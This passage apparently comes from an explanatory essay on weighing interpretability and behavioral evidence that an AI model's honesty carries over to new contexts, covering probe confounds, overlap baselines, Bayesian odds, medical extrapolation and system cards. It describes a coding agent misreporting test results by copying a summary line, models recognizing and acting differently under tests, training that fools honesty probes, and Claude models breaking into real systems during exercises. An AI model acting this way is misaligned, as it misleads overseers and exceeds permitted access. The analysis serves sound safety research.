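Two further results suggest ways to guard against this. The match failed when the test sentences used names missing from the formula's training data. When the formula could only rotate the activations, which amounts to assuming that features are directions, the match was nearly perfect only in a fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues see this as intuitive evidence that features are directions but say they can't justify the intuition formally.

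Most of the experiments on sycophancy and values used directions, so the theorem doesn't undermine them. But they can make two contexts look more separate than they are. If a model represents honesty in a more complicated way in one context, a search for directions will miss it there.

### A confound in both datasets

A *confound* is something that varies along with the property a researcher wants to study. Suppose a developer collects honest and dishonest outputs from the chat and the coding agent, and in both collections the honest outputs also happen to follow the user's instructions better. The network has three activations. The first responds to honesty in the chat, the second to honesty in the agent's reports, and the third to following instructions in either context. Subtracting averages gives these "honesty" directions:

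chat: (1, 0, 3)

coding agent: (0, 1, 3)

Their cosine similarity is 9/10, or 0.9, but all of it comes from following instructions. Without the third activation it would be 0.

Confounds that differ between the contexts instead lower the measured similarity. Say the first activation responds to honesty in both contexts, the second to polite wording in chats, and the third to the length of reports. If honest chats are more polite and honest reports are longer, the honesty directions found in chats and reports might be (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3). Their cosine similarity is only 0.1, although the honesty component is the same in both.

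Published lie detectors have this problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built three test sets in which true statements lack a property they usually have. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", has the wrong brackets, while the false one, "[11]", has the right ones. In another, false answers are more likely than true ones because earlier examples in the prompt reward falsehood. In the third, the model plays a character who privately believes something false. Each of the eight probes they tried from earlier research failed at least one test.

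Good performance on a new subject doesn't rule out a confound either. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small Qwen model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all three datasets used the same template to make the model lie, so the probe may have learned to recognize the template rather than a general feature for lying. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the general point that if the true answer always matches the answer the model was told to give, nobody can tell which of them a probe detects. Researchers can find out only by testing cases in which the two differ.

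A probe's poor performance in a new context is just as ambiguous. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B's sycophantic lies failed to recognize five other types of truth and falsehood. But a probe trained on all the types together did well on every one, so one direction does work for all of them.

A probe can recognize honesty in both contexts even if the model itself doesn't use the direction the probe learned. If honesty is (1, 0) in the chat and (0, 1) in the coding agent, a probe trained on both can learn (1, 1), which detects honesty in either. A circuit found on mixed data can similarly combine two mechanisms. The study also found that probes carried over between sycophancy and the other types much better before post-training than after it, so a developer who finds a shared feature should check for it again after each major round of training.

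### An overlap score without a baseline

Suppose a developer reports that the honesty circuits for the chat and the coding agent have an overlap of 0.36 (36% of their combined parts). Whether this is a lot depends on how large the circuits are. If each circuit keeps a share q of the network's parts, chosen at random, they will have a share q² in common and cover 2q − q² between them. The overlap expected by chance is therefore:

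q² / (2q − q²) = q / (2 − q)

If two circuits each keep 5% of the parts, the overlap expected by chance is about 0.026, so an overlap of 0.36 is about 14 times chance. If they each keep half the parts, the overlap expected by chance is 0.33, so 0.36 is barely above chance.

Finding more overlap than random circuits have is also weak evidence of a shared honesty feature, because any two tasks will share the parts of the model that process the prompt and produce grammatical English. A better baseline would be the overlap between the chat's honesty circuit and the agent's circuit for something unrelated, such as choosing file names.

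*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software reported activity related to the people's emotions because it tested a huge number of points in the brain and some passed by chance. A developer who compares two contexts at 40 layers and reports the best result runs the same risk. If each layer has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the layers are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%.

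*Dead Salmons* recommends running the whole analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. In its example, a probe could use the activations of a randomized BERT to predict, to some extent, whether film reviews were positive. The probe can do this because the activations still carry information about the words. If a randomized model shows nearly as much "shared honesty" as the real one, the developer hasn't found anything that training produced.

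### The clock and the pizza

Even with perfect data, researchers can disagree about whether two mechanisms are the same, because they describe the mechanisms at different levels. The best-known dispute concerns modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add numbers as on a clock, but with 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks represented the numbers as points around circles. Some seemed to use the "clock" algorithm, which adds angles. On an ordinary clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Together they make 390°, which is the same as 30°, where 1 is.

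Others seemed to use the pizza algorithm, which finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the clock face. The midpoints of 12 and 1, 11 and 2, and 10 and 3 all lie on one line through the center. That line stands for the answer 1, and every other answer has its own line.

The pizza algorithm has a weakness. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact center, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The formulas for a candidate answer c show the difference, where θ is the angle between neighboring numbers:

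clock score = cos(θ(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(θ(a − b)/2)| × cos(θ(a + b − c))

The right answer always has a clock score of 1, but its pizza score on a clock face is 0.97 for 12 + 1, 0.26 for 10 + 3 and 0 for 1 + 7. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is opposite on one circle is closer on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it was always wrong when the inputs were certain distances apart. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for a clock network with three circles.

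McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza networks follow the same abstract algorithm, even though they seem to produce one behavior through two mechanisms. The algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave 3 when divided by 7, and several leave 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. According to McCracken and colleagues, each circle in the network similarly narrows down the answer, and a handful of circles together identify it. Clock and pizza would then be two ways of computing this partial information, just as programmers can write the same search procedure with different data structures.

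In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and deny that the textbook clock arises in practice. In hundreds of trained networks, the first-layer activations of the supposed clocks and pizzas formed nearly the same disc. This was true even of a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In networks that received the two numbers side by side instead of already combined, the activations formed a doughnut-shaped surface.

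| Level of description | Are the "clock" and "pizza" networks the same? |
|---|---|
| Answers to ordinary problems | Yes |
| Abstract algorithm | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Shape of the first-layer activations | Almost, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| How strongly the score depends on the distance between the inputs | No, in the two networks that Zhong and colleagues compared in detail |
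| Individual weights | No |

This dispute is partly factual, since Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues find that activations in both kinds of network depend on the distance between the inputs. But much of it is about the level of description, where both sides can be right. Williams and colleagues argue that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts, and that the best choice depends on the researcher's goal, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception.

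The best level for predicting behavior seems to be the coarsest one that still separates cases where behavior would differ. The abstract algorithm is enough to predict that both networks will add correctly on ordinary problems. But predicting which sums go wrong when a network loses some of its circles requires knowing how much the score depends on the distance between the inputs.

At a coarse level of description, a coding agent that checks the log and one that copies the summary line both take a result from the test run and put it in the report. They behave differently in a crash, so that level is too coarse for the company. At the finest level, no two prompts produce exactly the same activations, so nothing is ever shared. Polger and Shapiro's criterion doesn't settle which level to use, because it leaves out future conditions. The developer has to list those conditions, such as a crash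 or a new system prompt, before choosing a level. Someone who chooses after seeing the results can nearly always find a level at which the mechanism is shared.

### Five kinds of sameness

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five dimensions along which mechanisms in different models can correspond. They also work for two contexts in one model:

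- **Function:** the components do the same job, such as comparing a claim with the evidence.
- **Position:** they are in the same place, such as the same layer.
- **Development:** they appear at the same point in training.
- **Relation:** they interact with other components in the same way.
- **Configuration:** they occupy the same region of the space of weights or activations.

Trott tested two of these on attention heads that look at the immediately preceding piece of text, using nine copies of each of four small Pythia models, with each copy trained from different random starting weights. These heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps in nearly every copy, and a single curve accounted for 95% of the variation in their strength over training. Their position varied much more. So mechanisms can correspond closely on one dimension and only loosely on another.

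An overlap score for neurons measures position, and the cosine similarity of two directions measures configuration. A feature's relation to other parts of the model probably matters most for predicting behavior, because its effect depends on what the downstream parts do with it. A developer with saved copies of the model from throughout training could also study a feature's development. If honesty appeared in the chat long before it appeared in the coding agent, the two contexts might use separate mechanisms, or the agent might have learned late to use a feature that was already there.

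### What a credible claim would need

Suppose the developer removes each context's honesty direction from the coding agent in turn, after predicting that the effects will be similar. The developer uses projects that played no part in finding either direction, and gets these invented results:

| Direction removed from the coding agent | False reports |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The agent's own honesty direction | 35% |
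| The chat's honesty direction | 30% |
| A random direction, removed to the same extent | 6% |
| A direction for following instructions | 29% |

The last row weakens what would otherwise be strong evidence of a shared honesty feature, because it suggests that the chat direction may work mainly by affecting how well the agent follows instructions. To check, the developer could subtract from the chat direction the part that lies along the instruction direction, then remove only what is left. If false reports still rose to 25%, the two contexts would share something beyond instruction following, whereas a rise to only 7% would mean that the supposed honesty feature was mostly instruction following.

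The developer could also collect better data from the start by including true reports that break an instruction and false reports that follow every instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues used this approach to build a lie detector. They trained a simple probe on elementary facts together with answers that conflicted with instructions, and it passed all three of their tests.

A negative result also needs checking. If removing the chat direction had left false reports at 5%, the developer should repeat the experiment with the summary line deleted, in case the model had kept its reports accurate by copying that line. The developer should also look for honesty directions with a second method and at other layers, and correct for the extra attempts. A finding that depends on one dataset, one layer and one method may well be a product of those choices.

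## How should the two kinds of evidence be weighed against each other?

The company has honest reports from forty contexts and a finding that one feature underlies the honesty in two of them. It must now estimate how likely the model is to be honest when approving releases. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how far each kind of evidence should move that estimate.

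### Putting numbers on the evidence

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 80% is odds of 4. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by themselves plus 1. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

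The part in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. If the evidence is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

Suppose the claim is that the model's honesty carries over to approving releases, and that researchers find a shared feature in 90% of cases where a value carries over and in 50% of cases where it doesn't. The figures in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. If the claim starts at even odds, finding a shared feature multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which raises the probability to 1.8/2.8, or 64%. If the researchers look for one and don't find it, the odds are multiplied by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, and the probability falls to 0.2/1.2, or 17%.

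Evidence that an AI's values are unstable changes the estimate of their stability more than evidence that they are stable. Similarly, an unused circuit predicted failure at arithmetic better than a used one predicted success.

Now suppose a model has a 95% chance of behaving consistently in every test if the value carries over, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The ratio of these chances is about 3.2, which by itself would raise the probability that the value carries over from 50% to 76%. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, the company can multiply their ratios, which gives odds of 5.7 to 1, or a probability of 85%.

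They may well not be independent. Once the company has seen consistent behavior, the models it has to worry about are those that pass every test but whose honesty won't carry over. The internal finding helps only if a shared feature is less common among these models than among the good ones. The table keeps the figure for good models at 90% and varies the figure for the worrying ones:

| Worrying models with a shared feature | Likelihood ratio for sharing | Probability after both findings |
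|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5 | 93% |
| 50% (independent) | 1.8 | 85% |
| 83% | 1.08 | 77% |

In the bottom row, a worrying model usually passes because of a shared feature that all the tests activate but the new situation doesn't. The company has already learned from the model's behavior most of what it could learn from the internal finding, so the finding raises the probability by only about one percentage point, from 76% to 77%.

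The top row describes the opposite case, where worrying models usually pass the tests by using separate mechanisms, as the agent that copies the summary line does. In that case, finding a shared feature rules out the most likely way for the tests to mislead, so it is stronger evidence than it would be if the two kinds of evidence were independent. How much a developer learns by looking inside a model that has passed its tests therefore depends on why such models later fail, and there is little data on that.

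The quality of each test matters as well. Each row below starts from even odds:

| Evidence | Chance if the value carries over | Chance if it doesn't | Probability if found | Probability if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent behavior in varied tests | 95% | 30% | 76% | 7% |
| Consistent behavior in tests the model recognizes | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |
| Shared feature, from an overlap score | 90% | 50% | 64% | 17% |
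| Shared feature, from removal experiments with controls | 70% | 10% | 88% | 25% |

Good behavioral tests outweigh a crude overlap score, but careful experiments on the model's internals outweigh behavioral tests that the model recognizes as tests. A positive result is the more informative one from the removal experiments, while a negative result is the more informative one from the overlap score. The removal experiments rarely find sharing that isn't there, but they miss some real sharing, so a negative result from them is weaker evidence than one from the overlap score.

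The result also depends on the company's starting probability. If that were 10% instead of 50%, the combined ratio of 5.7 would raise it only to 39%. If the company started at 50% but needed to be 99% sure before letting the model work unsupervised, it would need a total ratio of 99, so its remaining evidence would have to contribute a factor of about 17.

### Mechanisms and outcomes in medicine

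Medical researchers have argued about a similar choice for decades. To find out whether a substance causes cancer, they can compare cancer rates in people with and without exposure to it, or they can study what it does inside cells. Russo and Williamson (2007) argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* that the health sciences rely on both kinds of evidence.

Williamson (2019) later defends the idea in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*. He says researchers normally have to establish that cause and effect are correlated, after allowing for confounds, and that some mechanism explains the correlation. He lists thirteen possible explanations for an observed correlation, and only one is that the first thing causes the second. For example, two trends may happen to rise together, as cases of coeliac disease and HIV did. Knowing about mechanisms helps researchers rule out the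 other explanations.

His example is mobile phones. The largest study found a correlation between the highest call time and certain cancers, and another large study in Sweden confirmed it. But the International Agency for Research on Cancer judged the evidence for any mechanism weak. It considered chance or bias the most likely explanation, though it didn't rule out a causal link.

This view conflicts with evidence-based medicine, a movement that ranks kinds of evidence and puts clinical studies at the top. Williamson reproduces a training course's ranking that places laboratory and animal research below opinions.

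The thesis doesn't transfer directly to language models, because Williamson requires only that some mechanism exists, and every output of a network has one. The company needs to know whether the mechanism that produced its forty honest reports will also produce the releases, which is closer to asking whether a result in rats holds for people.

### The extrapolator's circle

Researchers who study one population to learn about another have to show that the two are alike in the ways that matter. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel describes a problem with this that he calls the extrapolator's circle. For example, if researchers already know enough about people to say that a chemical affects them as it affects rats, they don't seem to need to study rats.

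The company has the same problem. To learn whether the honesty feature will work when the model approves releases, the company would have to study the model approving releases. But then it could check directly whether the reports were honest.

Steel's solution is to compare only the stages of a process where the two populations are most likely to differ. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* describes Steel's main example, aflatoxins, which are mold poisons that cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. To learn which animal is the better guide to people, researchers compared how all three species break the poison down. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, while rats and people did not. Human cells in a dish also showed the same kind of mutation as the cells of living rats. Rats were therefore the better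 model, and researchers could establish this without poisoning people.

In *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) deny that this escapes the circle. Every comparison in the example needed data from humans or human cells, and they argue that such data make the rat study redundant. Williamson replies that evidence about the target can be good enough to show that the target is similar but too weak to show the effect.

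Williamson seems to be right about aflatoxins, because the experiments in a dish showed only mutations, and the rat studies linked those mutations to tumors. He also cites benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical for which there were no human studies of exposure and cancer. The cancer agency still concluded that it causes cancer in people, because animal studies had established both the effect and the mechanism, and there was excellent evidence that the human mechanism was similar. The agency did not conclude the same about d-limonene, which causes cancer in male rats through a protein that only male rats have.

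A developer could make the same sort of partial comparison by giving the model logs from imitation releases and checking whether the honesty feature is active and still affects what the model writes. This might take far fewer runs than the 300 clean ones needed to put the failure rate below 1%, but it would work only for conditions that somebody thought to imitate. Howick and colleagues also warn that researchers may miss a route around a stage that every influence on the outcome seems to pass through. The coding agent can bypass the honesty feature in this way by copying the summary line.

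The aflatoxin researchers also had an advantage over the company, because they already knew that people exposed to the poison had a higher risk of cancer. The company has no past overnight releases to look at. In *Extrapolation of causal effects*, Khosrowi (2019) argues that Steel's method is unlikely to help with predictions in economics and public policy, at least with the kinds of evidence researchers in those fields prefer.

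A shared mechanism can also fail to produce the same effect because something else counteracts it. In the early twentieth century, Nikolai Anitschkow showed that dietary cholesterol damages rabbits' arteries through a mechanism that also exists in humans. But rats and some other animals that aren't herbivores didn't develop the disease, which suggests that they have a second mechanism that counteracts the first. Humans might have had one too, so Williamson thinks scientists were right not to consider the effect proved in humans. Similarly, a coding agent could have an honesty feature and still act dishonestly because a strong push to finish the task overrides it.

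This may be why Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, trust such evidence more when it counts against extrapolating than when it counts in favor. Finding that people lack the rat protein is a good reason not to extrapolate from rats, but finding a mechanism in both species doesn't show what else is present in each. The illustrative figures for sharing were asymmetric in the same way, with a fall to 17% and a rise to only 64%.

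### When a plausible mechanism made things worse

Heart attacks often leave patients with extra beats, in which the heart contracts before it has filled. These can turn into a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes. In the 1980s, doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppress extra beats, expecting fewer sudden deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, randomly assigned heart attack patients to one of these drugs or a placebo. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the first step of the mechanism worked as expected. Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Disturbances of the heart's rhythm, which the drugs were supposed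 to prevent, caused two-thirds of all the deaths.

Howick and colleagues conclude that the drugs set off a mechanism nobody had suspected. They add that many drugs sometimes worsen the condition they treat. Epilepsy drugs, for example, can cause seizures.

A developer could make the same mistake with steering. Suppose it strengthens the honesty feature in the coding agent, confirms that a probe now gives higher scores, and releases the model without comparing the agent's reports with the logs. Like the count of extra beats, the probe score measures only an intermediate step, and the earlier experiments with inverted directions show that changing such a step can have the opposite of the intended effect.

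The philosopher Bennett Holman disputes what the trial shows about mechanisms. According to Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, Holman found that many experts had doubted the theory from the start. Even Bernard Lown, a prominent cardiologist who promoted it, thought only a minority of patients needed their extra beats suppressed. The drug companies and the US Food and Drug Administration held a conference to decide what evidence the drugs would need for approval. A cardiologist with industry funding led the panel, which accepted suppression of extra beats in place of evidence about survival. Holman therefore thinks the case can't settle whether evidence from trials is better than evidence about mechanisms.

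On either account, somebody should have counted deaths much sooner. The trial isn't a counterexample to Russo and Williamson's thesis, which requires evidence that patients on the drugs lived longer. Nobody had shown that before the trial. Holman's version is also a warning for AI companies, because a developer that wants to release its model has a motive to choose an internal measure that is easy to pass.

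### The case for putting behavior first

People who would give behavior more weight can point out that an internal finding predicts the model's reports only if several further assumptions hold. Any of these may be wrong, as the assumption about extra beats was.

They can also question the quality of the internal findings. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that reverse-engineering networks from their neurons and circuits has produced almost nothing of lasting use. It describes a popular method for showing which parts of an image a network relies on, whose results barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. A neuron in BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on a different dataset it responded most strongly to other kinds. DeepMind researchers spent months studying one circuit in a 70-billion-parameter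 model, but the parts they found performed less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

These are reasons to think that the likelihood ratio for many internal findings is close to 1. The company can't learn much about this network from a method that would report a shared honesty feature in almost any network.

The essay also argues more generally that an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind, about a paragraph, can't capture the terabytes of weights in a leading model without leaving out rare cases, which is where safety failures tend to occur. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to explain a whole model, but the company only wants to know whether the agent takes its results from the log or from the summary line. The answer fits in one sentence. That sentence could be wrong about one job in a thousand, but an ordinary set of behavioral tests could easily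 miss that job too.

The AI Frontiers essay favors studying patterns of activity across many neurons over relying on tests alone. Researchers can use these patterns to detect and change traits such as honesty. The essay's criticisms therefore apply more to the research on circuits than to the steering experiments on sycophancy and values. Williams and colleagues reject the essay's charge that the field is reductionist, arguing that a mechanism can exist at any level and that lower levels are no more real than higher ones. On that view, a direction that changes how honestly a model reports is already part of a mechanism, so the dispute is partly about what the word "mechanism" means.

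Putting behavior first also suggests a way to handle new situations. Howick and colleagues propose introducing a promising treatment slowly and adjusting it in response to the results. The company could do the same by letting the model approve minor releases while a person reads the logs, and giving it more freedom as its record grows. This avoids much of the extrapolation problem because the evidence comes from the new situation itself. It works less well if one bad release could do great damage, or if the model behaves differently once the person stops checking.

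### The case for putting internals first

The best reason to give internal evidence more weight is that a model may be able to tell when it is being tested. Suppose such a model behaves well in 95% of tests whether or not its honesty carries over. Good behavior then has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so even a thousand clean tests would not change the company's estimate of whether the honesty carries over. A shared feature with a ratio of 1.8 would be the company's only evidence, though weak.

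Even without any deception, success in one place can be a poor guide to success in another. Howick and colleagues describe a nutrition program in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, after which severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among the youngest children. Planners copied the program in Bangladesh, where independent reviewers found little sign of any effect. Families often gave the food to other members, and the program had trained mothers, although men did the shopping and mothers-in-law often ran the household. Planners could not have foreseen these problems from the good results in India, but they might have by studying how food reached the children.

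Supporters of this position expect the tools to improve. AI Frontiers reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in 2025 for more interpretability work and hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. If such a scan could show every mechanism that affects the model's reports, including any that might override honesty, the ratio for an internal finding could be very high.

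Present methods are far from that. They can show that a feature is active and has some effect, but they can't rule out a counteracting mechanism that nobody has looked for. A developer that relied on internal evidence alone would be in the same position as the doctors who prescribed the heart drugs.

A more modest version uses internal evidence only as a veto. The company would never accept a shared feature as proof of honesty, but it would refuse to extrapolate to any context where the mechanism clearly differed. In medicine, a veto like this might have saved lives. The drug benoxaprofen worked well in trials on patients aged 18 to 65, then killed a number of elderly people. The liver breaks the drug down, and doctors already knew that the livers of frail old people work less well. Howick and colleagues are skeptical of most reasoning from mechanisms, but they accept this kind of warning.

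A veto would also lead the company to turn down some safe models, because a model can be honest in two contexts for different reasons, as happens with backup mechanisms.

### Using each as a check on the other

Williams and colleagues think contrasting behavioral with mechanistic evidence is misleading, because each is hard to interpret without the other.

Much of the benefit of having both kinds of evidence comes when they disagree. Suppose the model behaves consistently in every test, but researchers find no shared feature. With the illustrative figures from earlier, and assuming independence, the odds are 3.17 × 0.2, or 0.63, which is a probability of 39%. The two findings nearly cancel out, and averaging them won't help the company much.

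Researchers can use the disagreement to decide what to test next. If the honesty feature isn't at work in the coding agent, something else must be keeping its reports accurate, and they can look for it. If they suspect the summary line, they can design a test without one. Because this test targets a specific weakness, it separates good models from bad ones much better than an ordinary test. If 90% of models whose honesty carries over would pass it, and only 10% of the others, passing would raise the probability from 39% to 85%, and failing would lower it to 7%.

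Pérez-González and Iranzo describe a similar division of labor in medicine. Researchers knew of mechanisms that might make a treatment for high blood pressure work differently in different ethnic groups, so they ran trials in those groups. Pérez-González and Iranzo call the role of this knowledge heuristic, because it led to the experiment but the patients' results supplied the evidence. They add that other background knowledge, such as rough medical experience, can also suggest experiments. Similarly, an experienced programmer might think of deleting the coding agent's summary line without looking at an activation.

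For now, this third position seems the most reasonable because it uses internal findings mainly to choose tests, so a mistaken finding leads to a wasted test instead of a false assurance. But it is weaker if both kinds of evidence have the same flaw. If a developer finds the honesty feature using the same conversations that it uses as behavioral tests, and the model recognizes those conversations as tests, the two results will agree and both may be wrong. The position also gives no guidance for when the model passes every targeted test but researchers still can't find out why it is honest. In that case, a company might reasonably release the model as a writing assistant but refuse to let it approve software overnight.

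### When training aims at the evidence

All of these likelihood ratios assume that nobody has trained the model to produce the evidence. Training on near-copies of a test is a familiar way to violate this assumption. If it raises the share of bad models that behave consistently from 30% to 90%, the ratio falls from 3.2 to 1.06, and a perfect record raises the probability that a model is good from 50% to 51% instead of 76%.

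Internal evidence can lose its weight in the same way. The simple probe, based on the direction (2, 1, 2), gave the honest average of (5, 2, 4) a score of 20. If a developer rewards the network during training for scoring high on this probe, the network could become more honest. But it could also learn to produce the activations (6, 2, 3) before a misreport, which also score 20 (12 + 2 + 6). The first number is higher than in the honest average and the third is lower, so later layers can still respond differently to the two and produce a false report.

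A real network has much more room for this, because its 3,584 activations can change in 3,583 independent directions without affecting the probe's score. Although training isn't designed to deceive the probe, it strengthens whatever raises the reward, and honesty is only one of the things that can.

Steel discusses a general version of this problem, in which an intervention changes a system that researchers had understood correctly. Trott retells Steel's example of a Malaysian village where a government irrigation project let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first almost everyone gained. But two crops a year had to be harvested quickly, so landowners began renting machines instead of hiring their poorer neighbors. They also stopped providing the feasts and bonuses that had secured them workers. Anyone who had predicted the project's effects from an accurate description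 of how the village used to work would have been wrong. Similarly, a probe may detect honesty accurately in a network until developers start training the network on the probe's output.

Choosing between models can have the same effect as training. Suppose a developer checks a model for a shared feature and retrains it if the feature is missing, making at most five attempts. If the value doesn't carry over in any version, and each version has an independent 50% chance of passing the check, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. If the value does carry over, the chance is almost 100%. So someone who was 50% confident that the value carries over, and hears only that the released model passed, should become about 51% confident. If they hear that the first version passed, the original ratio of 1.8 still applies. An outside reviewer therefore needs to know how many versions failed.

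The obvious remedy is to set aside some tests and internal measurements and not use them to reward or choose models. Training on only one kind of evidence, behavioral or internal, might leave the other fairly informative, which is a reason not to train on both. But the evidence set aside is never completely separate from the evidence used in training. For example, a second probe that uses the same data as the first and reads the next layer will probably learn a very similar direction, so a network that has learned to score well on the first may also score well on the second.

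## How do AI developers use the two kinds of evidence in safety assessments?

Before a company can operate an offshore oil platform in British waters, it has to write a *safety case*, a document that explains why the platform is safe enough to run. It contains claims, evidence such as test results, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. The main claim usually depends on several smaller ones.

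If the company wrote a safety case for letting its model approve releases overnight, one of the smaller claims would be that the model reports failed tests when nobody reads the logs. The honest reports from forty other contexts support this claim only if an argument connects those contexts to releases. The company could use behavioral evidence to argue that releases resemble the tested contexts in every respect that affects honesty. Or it could use evidence from the model's internals to argue that one honesty feature controls the model's reports in the tested contexts and will do the same for releases.

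AI developers mostly publish *system cards*, which are technical reports on how they trained and tested a model. A card is less structured than a safety case, and readers often have to work out which evidence supports which conclusion. A card can also report on a model's internals without using them to predict anything. The developer may have examined the activations only to explain something the model did, or to check whether it recognized that it was being tested.

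### The ratings for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

The two models that Anthropic released in November 2026 are the same network. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it, while organizations have to apply for Mythos.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the two models' system card section by section. Most of the alignment chapter covers behavior, including an automated audit, tests of honesty and self-serving bias, and a test of whether the model publishes harmful material to public collections of software. A separate section covers the model's internals.

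Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees. But he calls its risk ratings "ultimately a function of vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgment. For biological risks, he asks what higher score would have changed the rating. In safety-case terms, he is complaining that Anthropic doesn't give the arguments that would connect its evidence to its ratings.

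Behavioral evidence seems to have affected Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk more than evidence from model internals did. In July 2026, Anthropic described the alignment risk from Fable 5 as very low. By September it had raised the rating to low, citing greater uncertainty after its models misbehaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

The card uses model internals to check the behavioral audit. As cheema explains, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 for several internal states. A score of 2 to 5 means the evidence is weak, or the state is present but unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means the tools connect the state to a concrete choice. The share of transcripts that scored 6 or more for recognizing a test was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

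An invented example shows why cheema also wants to know the effect on behavior. Suppose Mythos 5.2 misbehaved in 1% of the transcripts where recognizing the test shaped a choice and in 4% of the others. The overall rate would be 0.43 × 1% + 0.57 × 4%, or 2.7%, but the rate in ordinary use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test, might be closer to 4%. (The comparison would be rough, since the scenarios that look most like tests may differ in other ways too.)

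Earlier cards use the two kinds of evidence in a similar way. In June 2026, Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with other models using "tests of its behavior". It used interpretability to support the narrower claim that when the model takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, it is aware that they are transgressive. In the card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. That is a reason to be careful about extrapolating from tests to real use, but it doesn't show that the features behind the model's good behavior differ between the two.

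### Putting activations into words

Anthropic's researchers have a newer tool for finding out what a model represents at a given moment. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of language models that translate activations into ordinary sentences and back:

1. The verbalizer receives the activations from one point in a text and writes a description of them.
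2. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activations.
3. Reinforcement learning trains both models to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original.

Suppose a coding agent's activations are (5, 2, 4). The reconstructor produces (5, 2, 3) from the description "about to name the failed tests", which has a squared error of 1. It produces (3, 1, 3) from the vaguer description "writing a report", which has a squared error of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. Training therefore favors the more specific description.

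Training doesn't directly check whether a description is true. If the verbalizer invents the detail that the report is for an impatient client, and the reconstructor ignores it, training doesn't penalize the invention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the explanations seem plausible and become more informative during training. This is encouraging, but any single explanation could still contain errors.

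Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to audit Claude Opus 4.6. In a simple demonstration with a rhyming couplet, it found that the model planned to end the line with "rabbit" before it got there. Each NLA explanation covers one activation, so an auditor learns what the model was representing at particular moments, such as when it did something strange.

To show that two contexts share an honesty feature, an auditor would need more than matching verbal explanations of the activations. Two different activation patterns can represent the same thing, and translating them into words tends to hide the difference. The auditor would still have to remove each pattern in both contexts to see whether removing them has the same effect.

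### One kind of misbehavior with three explanations

In September 2026, Anthropic released what is probably the most detailed published investigation of a model's misbehavior. It covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems, and examines three of them in depth. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises that required them to find secret information stored on a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

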